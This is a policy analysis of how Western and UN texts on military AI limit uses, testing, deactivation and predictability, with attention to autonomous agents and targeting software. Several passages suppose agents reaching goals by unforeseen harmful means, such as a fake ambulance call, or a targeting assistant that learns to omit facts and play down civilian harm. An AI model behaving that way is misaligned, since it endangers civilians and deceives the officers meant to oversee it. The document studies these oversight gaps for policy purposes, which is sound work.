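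They argue that defining the uses helps engineers design a system to fulfil them. But a company selling a commercial foundation model has trained it for many kinds of customer before the ministry defines any use, so the military's own engineering consists of writing instructions, perhaps training the model further, and building the software around it.

The phrase has the least effect on an agent. Suppose the air force takes the model in its engine tool, connects it to email, a purchasing system and the maintenance database, and gives it the job of keeping a fleet of aircraft flying. The use case still fits in a sentence: "maximize the number of aircraft ready to fly". But this describes a result, which the agent could pursue by ordering parts, reassigning mechanics or persuading inspectors to pass aircraft early.

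A use case would restrain this agent if it also listed the tools and data the agent may use and the people and systems it may affect. An official could reasonably cite the term "well-defined" to demand such a list, but NATO's published texts do not require anyone to write one. The term is therefore still meaningful for a general-purpose model, but its effect depends heavily on how strictly each ministry reads it.

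### The declaration's measures on bounds

Four of the ten measures in the Political Declaration relate most directly to limits on what a system may do. The commentary by Steene and Jenks is a good guide to what the American drafters meant, though it doesn't bind the other governments that endorsed the text.

Under measure H, states should ensure that military AI capabilities "have explicit, well-defined uses" and that engineers design them to fulfil those intended functions. The measure does not require states to remove any other functions a system has. The guidance software of an older missile can rarely do a second job, but a language model can perform hundreds of functions besides its intended one.

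Under Measure I, testing should be "appropriate and rigorous", within the well-defined uses and across the whole life cycle. Steene and Jenks take these adjectives to mean that the more serious the consequences of a failure, the more rigorous the tests should be. A program that helps to screen officers for promotion would need less rigorous testing than one that proposes targets.

The same measure has a special rule for systems that keep learning after they enter service. States should ensure, through processes such as monitoring, that these systems' "critical safety features have not been degraded". For example, a patrol drone might adjust its search pattern after every flight and be forbidden to fly over towns. As it learns, its operators should check that it still avoids towns. But if it learns to find smugglers by following fishing boats home, a tactic its designers never considered,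 the rule gives the operators no reason to object, because no safety feature has degraded. Only the general duty to keep testing the drone might reveal the tactic.

It is also uncertain which systems count as "self-learning". A language-model agent can change its behaviour while the model stays the same, for example by saving notes from one task and reading them before the next. The declaration has no definition that settles whether this counts as self-learning.

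Measure J calls for "appropriate safeguards to mitigate risks of failures". Its examples are the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the ability to respond, such as by disengaging or deactivating a system that shows unintended behaviour. Steene and Jenks point out that unintended consequences may result from lawful conduct, and that the measure covers systems with no part in an attack. The measure is therefore broader than the term "unintended engagement" in Directive 3000.09, which covers only uses of force. For example, measure J would apply if a logistics agent legally bought every truck tyre in a region and left the ambulances without any, although this would not be an unintended engagement under the directive.

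One safeguard that Steene and Jenks describe is an AI-enabled system that monitors a space rocket and destroys it if something goes wrong, faster than a person could. So a safeguard can be another machine that acts by itself. This works for a rocket because its engineers know the planned path and can specify how large a deviation is dangerous. An agent whose goal is to reduce an enemy's fighting capacity has no planned path to compare its actions with. Engineers could still program a monitor to react to particular forbidden acts, such as entering a civilian network, if they anticipated those acts.

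Under measure C, senior officials should "effectively and appropriately oversee" the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications. Steene and Jenks say this means more than the general supervision of a defence ministry, and they cite the Pentagon's senior review as an example. Measure C is broader than that review in one way, because it is "not limited to" weapons. A government that took it seriously would submit a program that drafts air campaigns to senior officials. But oversight need not include the power to veto a program, the declaration doesn't define "high-consequence", and the measure doesn't cover use.

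### What changed between February and November 2023

The State Department unveiled the first version of the Political Declaration at a summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023. That version listed twelve practices, whereas the final one has ten measures. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law, recorded that Washington had announced no endorsing states by late October. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states. The final wording dates from 9 November, according to AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

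The November version of the Political Declaration left the February clauses on well-defined uses and testing nearly unchanged, but it changed the clause on deactivation. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the February practices, under which states should "design and engineer" AI with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and the ability to disengage or deactivate misbehaving systems, in addition to other safeguards. The November version lists both abilities as examples of safeguards a state might choose.

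The change is defensible because the declaration covers software of every kind, and it would be strange to require a simple invoice-sorting program to have a built-in ability to detect unintended consequences. But the new wording also loosened the requirement for dangerous systems. The State Department, in its description of the guidelines quoted by Steene and Jenks, still calls for high-consequence applications to be "capable of being deactivated if they demonstrate unintended behavior". That description suggests a firmer commitment than the final text contains.

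The November version left out nuclear weapons. The February version had called on states to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use them. "Informing" could have included AI that interprets early-warning data. This was the only practice that reserved particular actions for people regardless of how well a machine performed. The text from the February 2026 summit in Spain also had no clause on human control of nuclear weapons. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, attributes that omission to nuclear-armed states, which would not want conditions on their arsenals. The same reluctance may explain the omission from the November version.

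The final text also omits the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the February text included in the duty of care for people who develop, deploy or use military AI. The final version of that duty mentions only "appropriate care". The omission is surprising because the phrase is central to Directive 3000.09 and to American diplomacy on autonomous weapons. Measure G retains part of the idea, saying that states should train the people who use or approve AI to make "context-informed judgments".

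Several smaller edits point the same way:

- Senior officials were to oversee "all" AI with high-consequence applications, and the word "all" is gone.
- States were to take "effective" steps to ensure that they use AI "only" in line with international law. The steps are now "appropriate", and "only" is gone.
- States were to "publish" their principles for military AI. They now pledge to release "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures.
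- Development methods were to be auditable. They are now auditable by a state's own "relevant defense personnel", and Steene and Jenks confirm that this doesn't include outsiders.
- States were to discuss how the practices should apply to exports of military AI. The final text doesn't mention exports.

The revision weakened some provisions but strengthened others. Training should now also guard against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's recommendation without thinking. States should now consider using AI to improve the protection of civilians. Safeguards should address "failures", whereas the last part of the February clause referred to "serious failures".

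The February definition of AI gave "taking action" as an example of what such machines do, and the November definition replaced it with "generating recommendations". Since these are only examples, a system that acts, such as an agent, is still covered. The new definition adds that AI may control a physical system or "perform tasks that remain purely in the digital realm", which describes a software agent fairly well.

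### Three wordings compared

The clauses on use and deactivation changed slightly as they passed from the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles to NATO's principles and then to the Political Declaration.

| Point | Pentagon principles (2020) | NATO (2021) | Political Declaration (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined uses | AI "will have explicit, well-defined uses" | AI "will have explicit, well-defined use cases" | States "should ensure" that AI has "explicit, well-defined uses" |
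| Intended functions | Engineers design AI to fulfil them | Allies develop and use AI according to them | Engineers design AI to fulfil them |
| What testers examine | Safety, security and effectiveness | Safety, security and robustness | Safety, security and effectiveness |
| Deactivation | AI must have the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | AI must allow for steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" | States should have "appropriate safeguards", of which deactivation is one example |

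The difference between "uses" and "use cases" probably has no practical effect. The difference in verbs matters more, because "should" in the declaration is weaker than "will" in the other two texts.

NATO's phrase "developed and used" applies the intended-function requirement to a system's use as well as its development, which the equivalent clauses in the other texts do not. Suppose an army buys a program for counting vehicles at border crossings and later uses it to choose targets. Engineers designed the program to fulfil its intended function, so the army has complied with that part of the Pentagon's principle and of measure H. It has not complied with NATO's wording, because it used the program for something other than that function. For American weapons, Directive 3000.09 closes this gap by separately requiring commanders to use a weapon consistently with its design and approval.

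A robust system keeps working when conditions change or an enemy interferes, while an effective one gets results. NATO's omission of effectiveness matters little, because armed forces measure it anyway. Neither requirement does much to constrain an open-ended optimizing agent, which might be both robust and effective because it has so many methods to fall back on. The safety tests would have to identify the unacceptable methods.

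The three clauses on deactivation would apply differently to a loitering munition that has no radio link after launch and shuts itself down when a 40-minute timer runs out. The munition arguably fails the Pentagon's wording, because nobody can deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. NATO's wording allows other steps, such as an order to return, but it requires some way to respond to unintended behaviour, and the timer runs for 40 minutes whatever the munition does. A government could argue that the timer alone is an appropriate safeguard under the declaration, at least for a munition with a small warhead over an empty sea.

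None of the clauses specifies who must be able to switch a system off. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 partly settles this for the United States. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it directs departments to ensure that nobody, including a company, can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" AI that American forces depend on. A developer that noticed its model misbehaving in military service could warn the military but not shut the model down on its own authority. This is compatible with all three texts, as long as the military keeps a working off switch and notices the problem in time.

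### Who stands behind the declaration now?

By late November 2024, the State Department publicly listed 58 endorsing states, up from 54 in March. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a notice from an American law firm, reports that 161 participants from 60 countries met that March to plan three working groups. Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States were to chair them. The number of endorsers may have changed since November.

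It is unclear whether the United States still supports the declaration. The Trump administration has not publicly withdrawn from it, as far as is known, but has not been promoting it either. In November 2025, a UN General Assembly committee approved two resolutions on military AI, with the United States and Russia as the notable opponents (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full assembly later adopted the broader resolution by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations.

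The United States gave its reasons in its *Explanation of vote*. It rejected any UN effort to assert control over AI, called itself the "gold standard" for AI use, and cited the Pentagon's ethical principles and its policy on autonomous weapons as the first of their kind. It also welcomed talks outside the UN with other countries, but did not mention the declaration, the obvious example of such talks. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for the same committee, does not mention the declaration either.

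Michael Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, and Lauren Kahn wrote *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* a week after the summit in Spain. They also say that the United States is stepping back from leadership, and they refer to the declaration's work on helping other countries as "previously done". This suggests that the working groups have stopped or slowed down.

The United States still prefers voluntary guidelines to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026). That preference is consistent with the declaration's non-binding form but is little evidence of US support for its content. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), a Ukrainian outlet's summary of a Washington Post report, reports that American and Russian negotiators removed provisions on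 ethics and oversight from a draft text on such weapons.

The summit in Spain, held in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, was the third in a series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain that began in The Hague. It is separate from the declaration, so a government can support one and not the other. Of the 85 countries that sent delegates, 35 signed the final document, *Pathways to Action*, at the meeting. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* lists some of the document's 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. Like the declaration, the document is not legally binding.

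Neither the United States nor China signed the joint declaration. The United States had endorsed the documents from both earlier summits, and China had endorsed the one from 2023. Several people at the summit told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitate to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).

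Support grew slowly after the meeting. RSIS counted 40 endorsers in late February, compared with more than 60 for the 2024 document. By July, the list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) had reached 45, including 24 of NATO's 32 members. The United States, Poland and all three Baltic states are among the eight members not on the list.

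## Do any of the texts require predictability?

None of the three texts explicitly requires a system to be predictable. Directive 3000.09 and NATO's published 2021 strategy contain no form of the word "predict". The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* contains one only in the phrase "making predictions", which it gives as an example of what artificial intelligence can do.

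The closest word to "predictable" in the Department of Defense directive is "anticipated", which appears four times, counting "unanticipated". The policy paragraph and the section on testing both require weapons to "function as anticipated". The glossary lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, and the section on testing also requires "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior".

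Emergent behaviour comes from the way parts interact and may not be present in any single part. Two patrol drones, each programmed to stay 200 metres from other aircraft, might push each other out of their assigned area even though neither was instructed to leave. The directive requires testers to look for such behaviour, but it does not say that a weapon fails if they find it.

NATO's principles and the declaration do not use "anticipated" as a standard either. They refer to "unintended consequences", and intention is different from foresight. A general may foresee that destroying a bridge will delay ambulances without intending the delay. An agent might also disable a radar by a method nobody had foreseen, and its owners could reasonably say that it did what they intended. A rule against unintended behaviour would hardly apply to that method unless somebody objected to it.

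### Results, means and consequences

People who call a system predictable may mean any of three things. They can be defined with the model of an agent that chooses its actions from a set *A*:

- Results are reliable if the agent reaches its goal with at least some stated probability, such as 95 per cent.
- Means are foreseeable if people can write down beforehand a list *M* of methods, short enough to examine, and the agent always uses a method on the list.
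- Consequences are bounded if every action in *A* would cause less harm than some limit *L*, whichever one the agent chooses.

The result of a chess engine's game can be much easier to predict than its moves. Suppose an engine rated 3,400 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength, plays a good club player rated 1,800. The Elo formula gives the engine an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−1600/400)), or about 0.9999 points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. An observer can be almost certain that the engine will win, but would often guess its next move wrong, because in the middle of the game it may have 30 or more legal moves.

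Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, discussed this combination in a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, using the chess champion Garry Kasparov as an example. He later called it "Vingean uncertainty", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write convincing characters much cleverer than himself. As an agent becomes more intelligent than its observer, the observer becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome. Yudkowsky explains that anyone who could always predict a chess master's next move could play just as well by making those moves.

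Predicting the outcome confidently depends on knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. If the observer wrongly believed that the engine was playing to lose, they would find its moves as hard to guess as before and would also predict the wrong result. This matters for a trained system whose goal may differ from the one its designers specified.

The chess engine's results are reliable, but its individual moves are unforeseeable. This is no cause for worry, because it can only move pieces on 64 squares. An open-ended optimizing agent in a war might have equally reliable results and equally surprising means, with no comparable limit on the consequences.

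If a requirement covers only results, a safe system and a dangerous one can both meet it. Suppose testers run two systems 100 times each against an enemy radar. The first silences the radar by jamming it in 96 trials. The second jams it in 88 trials and, in eight more, draws the crew away with a false call for help from an ambulance service, a trick that would endanger real ambulances. Both succeed 96 per cent of the time. The probability of success is a sum over all the methods a system might use, Σ P(*m*) × P(success | *m*), so a tester who records only the total cannot see which methods contributed.

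Greater ability can make this problem worse. An improved engine wins more reliably, but its moves may become harder for a given observer to predict. A ministry that rewarded contractors only for better results could therefore end up with less predictable systems. This does not happen in every domain. Perfect play at noughts and crosses is easy to predict because the game has so few options. Engineers can therefore make a system somewhat more predictable by restricting what it can do.

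Despite Yudkowsky's argument, an engineer can predict the moves of a chess engine with fixed settings and no randomness by running a second copy, which will make the same move in the same position. A military can do the same with a weapon's software if it knows what the weapon's sensors will detect. In a war it rarely knows this, because much of what the sensors detect depends on the enemy and the surroundings.

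### Technical and operational predictability

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 study by Arthur Holland Michel published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical from operational predictability. A system is technically predictable if it performs its task as consistently in service as it did in tests or earlier use. It is operationally predictable to the extent that people can anticipate its individual actions in the field.

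Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. Even if the drone never malfunctions and its operators are confident of getting a map, they cannot predict which turns it will take, because they do not know what is in the tunnels. He concludes that every autonomous system has some operational unpredictability, because people use such systems in situations they cannot fully anticipate.

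Technical predictability is close to reliable results, and operational predictability is close to foreseeable means. The study also notes that diplomats often use "predictability" in another sense, to mean how well people can anticipate the effects of using a weapon. This sense is related to bounded consequences, but a commander might correctly anticipate a very large effect and do nothing to limit it.

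The study treats understandability, which depends on the person as well as the machine, as separate from predictability. A driver can predict what the brake pedal will do without understanding hydraulics, and a physicist who understands why dice fall as they do still cannot predict the next throw.

This distinction matters for the three texts because they address understanding more than prediction. NATO requires AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and the Pentagon and the declaration both call for personnel to understand a system's capabilities and limitations. A good account of capabilities and limitations helps people predict what a system will do. But a contractor could also make a system more understandable with software that explains each decision after the event, and that explanation would come too late for a commander deciding whether to launch.

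### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the Geneva Conventions, explicitly asks for predictability. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and restrictions on all others.

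The ICRC does not want to prohibit all automation. Laurent Gisel, the head of its weapons unit, told AFP that a warship's missile defences carry relatively limited risk on the high seas, where incoming missiles have identifiable signatures. Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* reports that he was more worried about loitering munitions that seek out radars. If a radar were on infrastructure that civilians also use, the munition would work as designed, but the operator who launched it might not have foreseen what it would destroy.

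The legal argument for the ban starts from existing rules. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. It also forbids attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage, and applying that rule requires a forecast. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the second rule. All three policy texts require compliance with the law of war, so they indirectly require commanders to predict the civilian harm from an attack. Commanders need not predict how the means of attack will behave, and the rule does not apply to software that takes no part in attacks.

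The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change its status between launch and strike. The restriction would help a commander's forecast stay accurate after launch, but it would not make the weapon's software more predictable.

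### How predictability entered the UN text and left it

The UN negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts worked on elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group decided by consensus, so a few states could block a provision that most others wanted.

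The December 2025 version did not use the word "predictable", but it prohibited the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. Users were to control the effects by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon could undertake by itself. The limit on engagements goes beyond Directive 3000.09, under which an agent could complete hundreds of engagements in succession.

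GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) also says that states should ensure a weapon cannot significantly modify its own "mission parameters" without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. None of the three Western texts has this measure. Under it, a drone sent to find launchers in one valley could not add bridges to its targets on its own. This is closer to a limit on objectives than anything in the directive, but the drone could still choose how to find the launchers. An agent whose authorized mission was already as broad as "reduce the enemy's fighting capacity" would not need to modify it.

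Türkiye later gave a similar reading. Its delegate said that the paragraph on mission parameters "does not preclude autonomous functions" within parameters that a human has already authorized, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026.

On 7 July 2026, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated a draft whose paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he also proposed dropping the qualifier "adequate" and applying the requirement to a weapon's effects as well as its operation.

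One delegation supported the provision, saying on 2 September that it provided a basis for meaningful human control, according to the United Nations. But the next day the chair acknowledged that some states did not think these words were agreed terms of humanitarian law or had a shared meaning. The transcript of that session, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows him trying to save the paragraph by adding an explanation of each term.

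He did not succeed. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The organization names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but does not attribute this deletion to either. Austria complained of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute.

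A softer requirement takes their place. At the preparatory meeting that followed, transcribed in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch described it as requiring that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit seems to have survived in some form, since on the final day Türkiye listed the paragraph containing it among those agreed.

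Compared with the three Western texts, the December 2025 draft is strongest on consequences. None of the four requires a list of permitted methods.

| Text | Reliable results | Foreseeable means | Bounded consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons must "function as anticipated" | Analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour | Limits on the time and area of engagements; fewer unintended engagements |
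| NATO principles | Tests of safety, security and robustness | AI must be "appropriately understandable" | Ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences |
| Political Declaration | Tests of safety, security and effectiveness | Personnel understand capabilities and limitations | "Appropriate safeguards" |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Tests in realistic simulations | No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Effects anticipated and limited; caps on targets, time, area and number of engagements |

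The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

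### Should a military require it?

The military objection to a strict requirement is that useful weapons have to adapt. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries", and an enemy who can foresee a weapon's behaviour can defeat it. Some anti-ship missiles weave as they approach so that a ship's guns cannot aim ahead of them. A rule that the owner must know every turn beforehand would ban these missiles without protecting anyone.

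Armies do not demand full predictability from people either. Many Western forces teach officers to tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. If a colonel orders a lieutenant to take a hill and she uses a route he never considered, he will probably praise her for it.

Some governments doubt that new rules are needed. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. If they can, a rule that banned a weapon only because its methods were hard to foresee might lead to more civilian deaths.

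These are good arguments against requiring people to foresee each action, and the UNIDIR study suggests that no autonomous system could meet such a requirement. They are much weaker against a requirement to know the range of actions. The missile's owner cannot predict whether it will turn left or right but knows that it will turn, stay within a corridor and hit a ship or the sea. The missile is hard for the enemy to aim at because of the order of its turns, which the owner can leave to chance.

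The comparison with soldiers also omits the colonel's reasons for trusting the lieutenant. He cannot predict her route, but her training and the threat of a court martial make him fairly sure that she will not poison a reservoir to get the defenders off the hill, though soldiers do sometimes commit atrocities. With an agent that ranks actions by their effect on a score, he would need separate evidence that it would not poison the reservoir.

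Scale also matters, because if an army installs the same software in 1,000 vehicles, all of them may respond to an unusual situation with the same unforeseen method on the same day. One lieutenant's bad idea affects one hill, and another officer in her place would probably have had a different idea.

Bounded consequences concern the worst case. A weapon might well harm fewer civilians on average than the one it replaces, as Russia argues, and still cause a rare disaster. A military could accept surprising tactics from a weapon that carries one small warhead, flies for 40 minutes and cannot reach a town. It would have far less reason to accept them from an agent with access to a whole theatre's munitions and networks, unless somebody had first listed the methods the agent may use.

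## Which military AI systems do the limits not reach?

An agent with access to a whole theatre's munitions and networks would most likely be software in a headquarters, and Directive 3000.09 does not apply to most headquarters software. Paragraph 1.1.b lists seven things outside the directive's scope:

- Autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities.
- Unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are.
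- Unguided munitions.
- Munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire.
- Mines.
- Unexploded ordnance.
- Autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

The exclusions for munitions, mines and ordnance have little to do with AI, but because of those for cyberspace, unarmed platforms and non-weapons, the limits don't cover many of the ways an open-ended optimizing agent could act.

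### Cyberspace, unarmed platforms and non-weapons

Suppose a commander wants to disable an enemy radar for one night. A missile that searched for radars by itself would be an autonomous weapon, and senior officials would have to approve it twice. An agent that broke into the air-defence network, moved from one computer to the next and shut the radar down would be a cyberspace capability, so the directive would not apply. Because this exclusion depends on the method of attack, it would hold even if the agent also cut off a hospital's electricity.

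The 2012 directive also excluded cyberspace systems, probably in part because cyber operations have their own approval process. The rules for that process are mostly classified, so outsiders can't tell whether they limit an agent's choice of methods. Such limits would matter because an agent breaking into a network has more freedom than almost any physical weapon. Each computer it enters may offer new tools, passwords and routes to other machines.

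An unarmed drone can patrol for days and choose its own route without coming under the Department of Defense directive. If it finds a tank and sends the coordinates to a missile battery, the directive applies to the battery but apparently not to the drone. This depends on what counts as part of the weapon system. The directive uses the definition in the department's dictionary, which includes the related equipment, services and people that a weapon needs to function. A lawyer could therefore argue that the drone is part of the weapon system if the missiles can't find a target without it. The argument is weaker for a program that serves a hundred different weapons.

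The exclusion for systems that are not weapons was new in 2023. It probably only confirmed what the directive's title, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, already implied, but it is now hard to argue that the directive covers planning software.

### Software that only recommends

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how a targeting program might work. Analysts ask it to find and rank targets in an area. Its agents combine intercepted messages, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, she asks for options that use only forces already in position. The program proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and updates its estimate of civilian harm. Officers, including a military lawyer,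 then decide whether to attack.

The agents in this example apply no force, so the directive doesn't require anyone to test them or submit them to senior review. The directive covers the munition, but only as a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. If the munition has no autonomous mode, it is exempt from senior review, so a service could pair it with a highly autonomous planning agent without having to submit either to senior officials.

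The directive's glossary does set one firm limit by defining an operator as a person, so an AI agent can't take the operator's place in choosing the target. If the agent sent its choices straight to a launcher, the two together would select and engage targets by themselves.

| What the agent does | What a person does | Likely status under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Lists potential targets | Selects one and orders a strike | Agent outside the directive; munition semi-autonomous |
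| Times the missiles fired at a particular tank formation | Selects the formation beforehand | Semi-autonomous |
| Sends targets to a missile launcher | Watches and can stop each engagement | Autonomous; needs senior review unless it is an exempt defence |
| Breaks into a network and disables a radar | Approves the operation, or does nothing | Outside the directive |

The directive sets no minimum for how long a person must spend on a target or how much they must know about it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* mentions reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 American campaign in Iran. One officer approving them all would have had about 86 seconds for each attack, or about 14 minutes if ten officers had shared the work.

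Claude is part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, which displays combined intelligence on a digital map. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an Army corps used Maven several years ago to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Some of the people it replaced may have been a useful check. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute argues that conventional planning has checks and balances because it involves many people with different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI reached its decision.

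The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, writes that the Pentagon has reportedly used AI in Iran to generate hundreds of target recommendations, rank them and even evaluate whether the targeting is legal.

A person can also choose only among the options on the screen. If an agent examines 5,000 buildings and lists 50, the officer who approves ten of them never considers the other 4,950. An open-ended agent could increase its score by acting through the officers, without a weapon of its own. If its engineers had trained it on how often officers accepted its suggestions, it might learn to leave out facts that count against them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list playing down civilian harm among the possible failures of these systems. Their evidence comes from experiments with advanced models, not from military operations.

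Mistakes made before launch can be as deadly as a weapon that misses its target. During the Iran campaign, an American strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The school had been labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Neither NOTUS nor NDTV attributes the error to AI. But a semi-autonomous missile can pass every test in the directive and still hit a school if the people who select its targets have the wrong information.

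### The agent network and the targeting doctrine of 2026

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project to use AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting, in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* (DOW is the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The project's partners are the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. It builds on Maven, which the US military already uses in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

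According to the department, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and leaves commanders in charge of every decision. If so, it is a decision-support system and the directive doesn't apply to it. The department also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but its announcement sets no standard for them.

The Pentagon's chief AI office, the CDAO, describes the project as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. "Execution" may mean only that an agent passes an approved order to a pilot. It could also mean that an agent adjusts an attack as events change. If the agent began choosing new targets for a weapon, the directive would apply to the agent and weapon together.

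The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the department is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model within an autonomous weapon. The directive therefore does not seem to cover how the American military uses its most capable AI models.

In April the Pentagon also approved a revised doctrine publication on joint targeting, the procedure US forces use to decide what to attack. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg described it in a report republished by NDTV. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's systems, in which a person initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

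How much this change matters depends on what the AI initiates. If it sends an unarmed drone to take another photograph, the directive doesn't apply. If it launches a missile while an officer watches, the missile is part of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which would need senior approval for offensive strikes. Doctrine guides commanders but doesn't override that requirement.

The new doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement whatever tools they use. The doctrine acknowledges a need for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide them.

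A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This statement concerns present systems and the chapter concerns future ones, so both may be accurate. The statement also depends on what "select" means. The directive's glossary defines target selection as identifying a target or a specific group of targets "for engagement". An agent that puts a building at the top of a strike list comes close to selecting a target, especially when the officer does little to check the list.

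### Should the directive cover agents?

Writing in the online journal Just Security, Tan argues that the directive's definitions need tightening but not an overhaul. For example, he finds it unclear where the Pentagon's categories place "agentic warfare", a term the company Scale AI uses for systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. He also suggests that autonomy may in future lie mainly in a network of connected platforms, which would make definitions that focus on the weapon harder to apply.

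Tan also wants a clearer definition of a specific target group. In his example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful that an operator selected those targets. A planning agent that revises its target list every few seconds could make this problem more common, because the list an officer approved would soon be out of date.

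Tan notes that some weapons can already operate autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. Anduril's Altius drone may be one example. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage. The directive partly addresses this problem by requiring commanders to ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption, unless senior officials approve.

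Some members of Congress want a broader change than Tan does. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to update its policies, including the directive, to cover AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force. The updated policies would have to set requirements for approval, testing, human involvement and auditing. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they would cover operational planning, target development and "weaponeering", which means choosing the munitions to use against a target. Clark called this a "big change".

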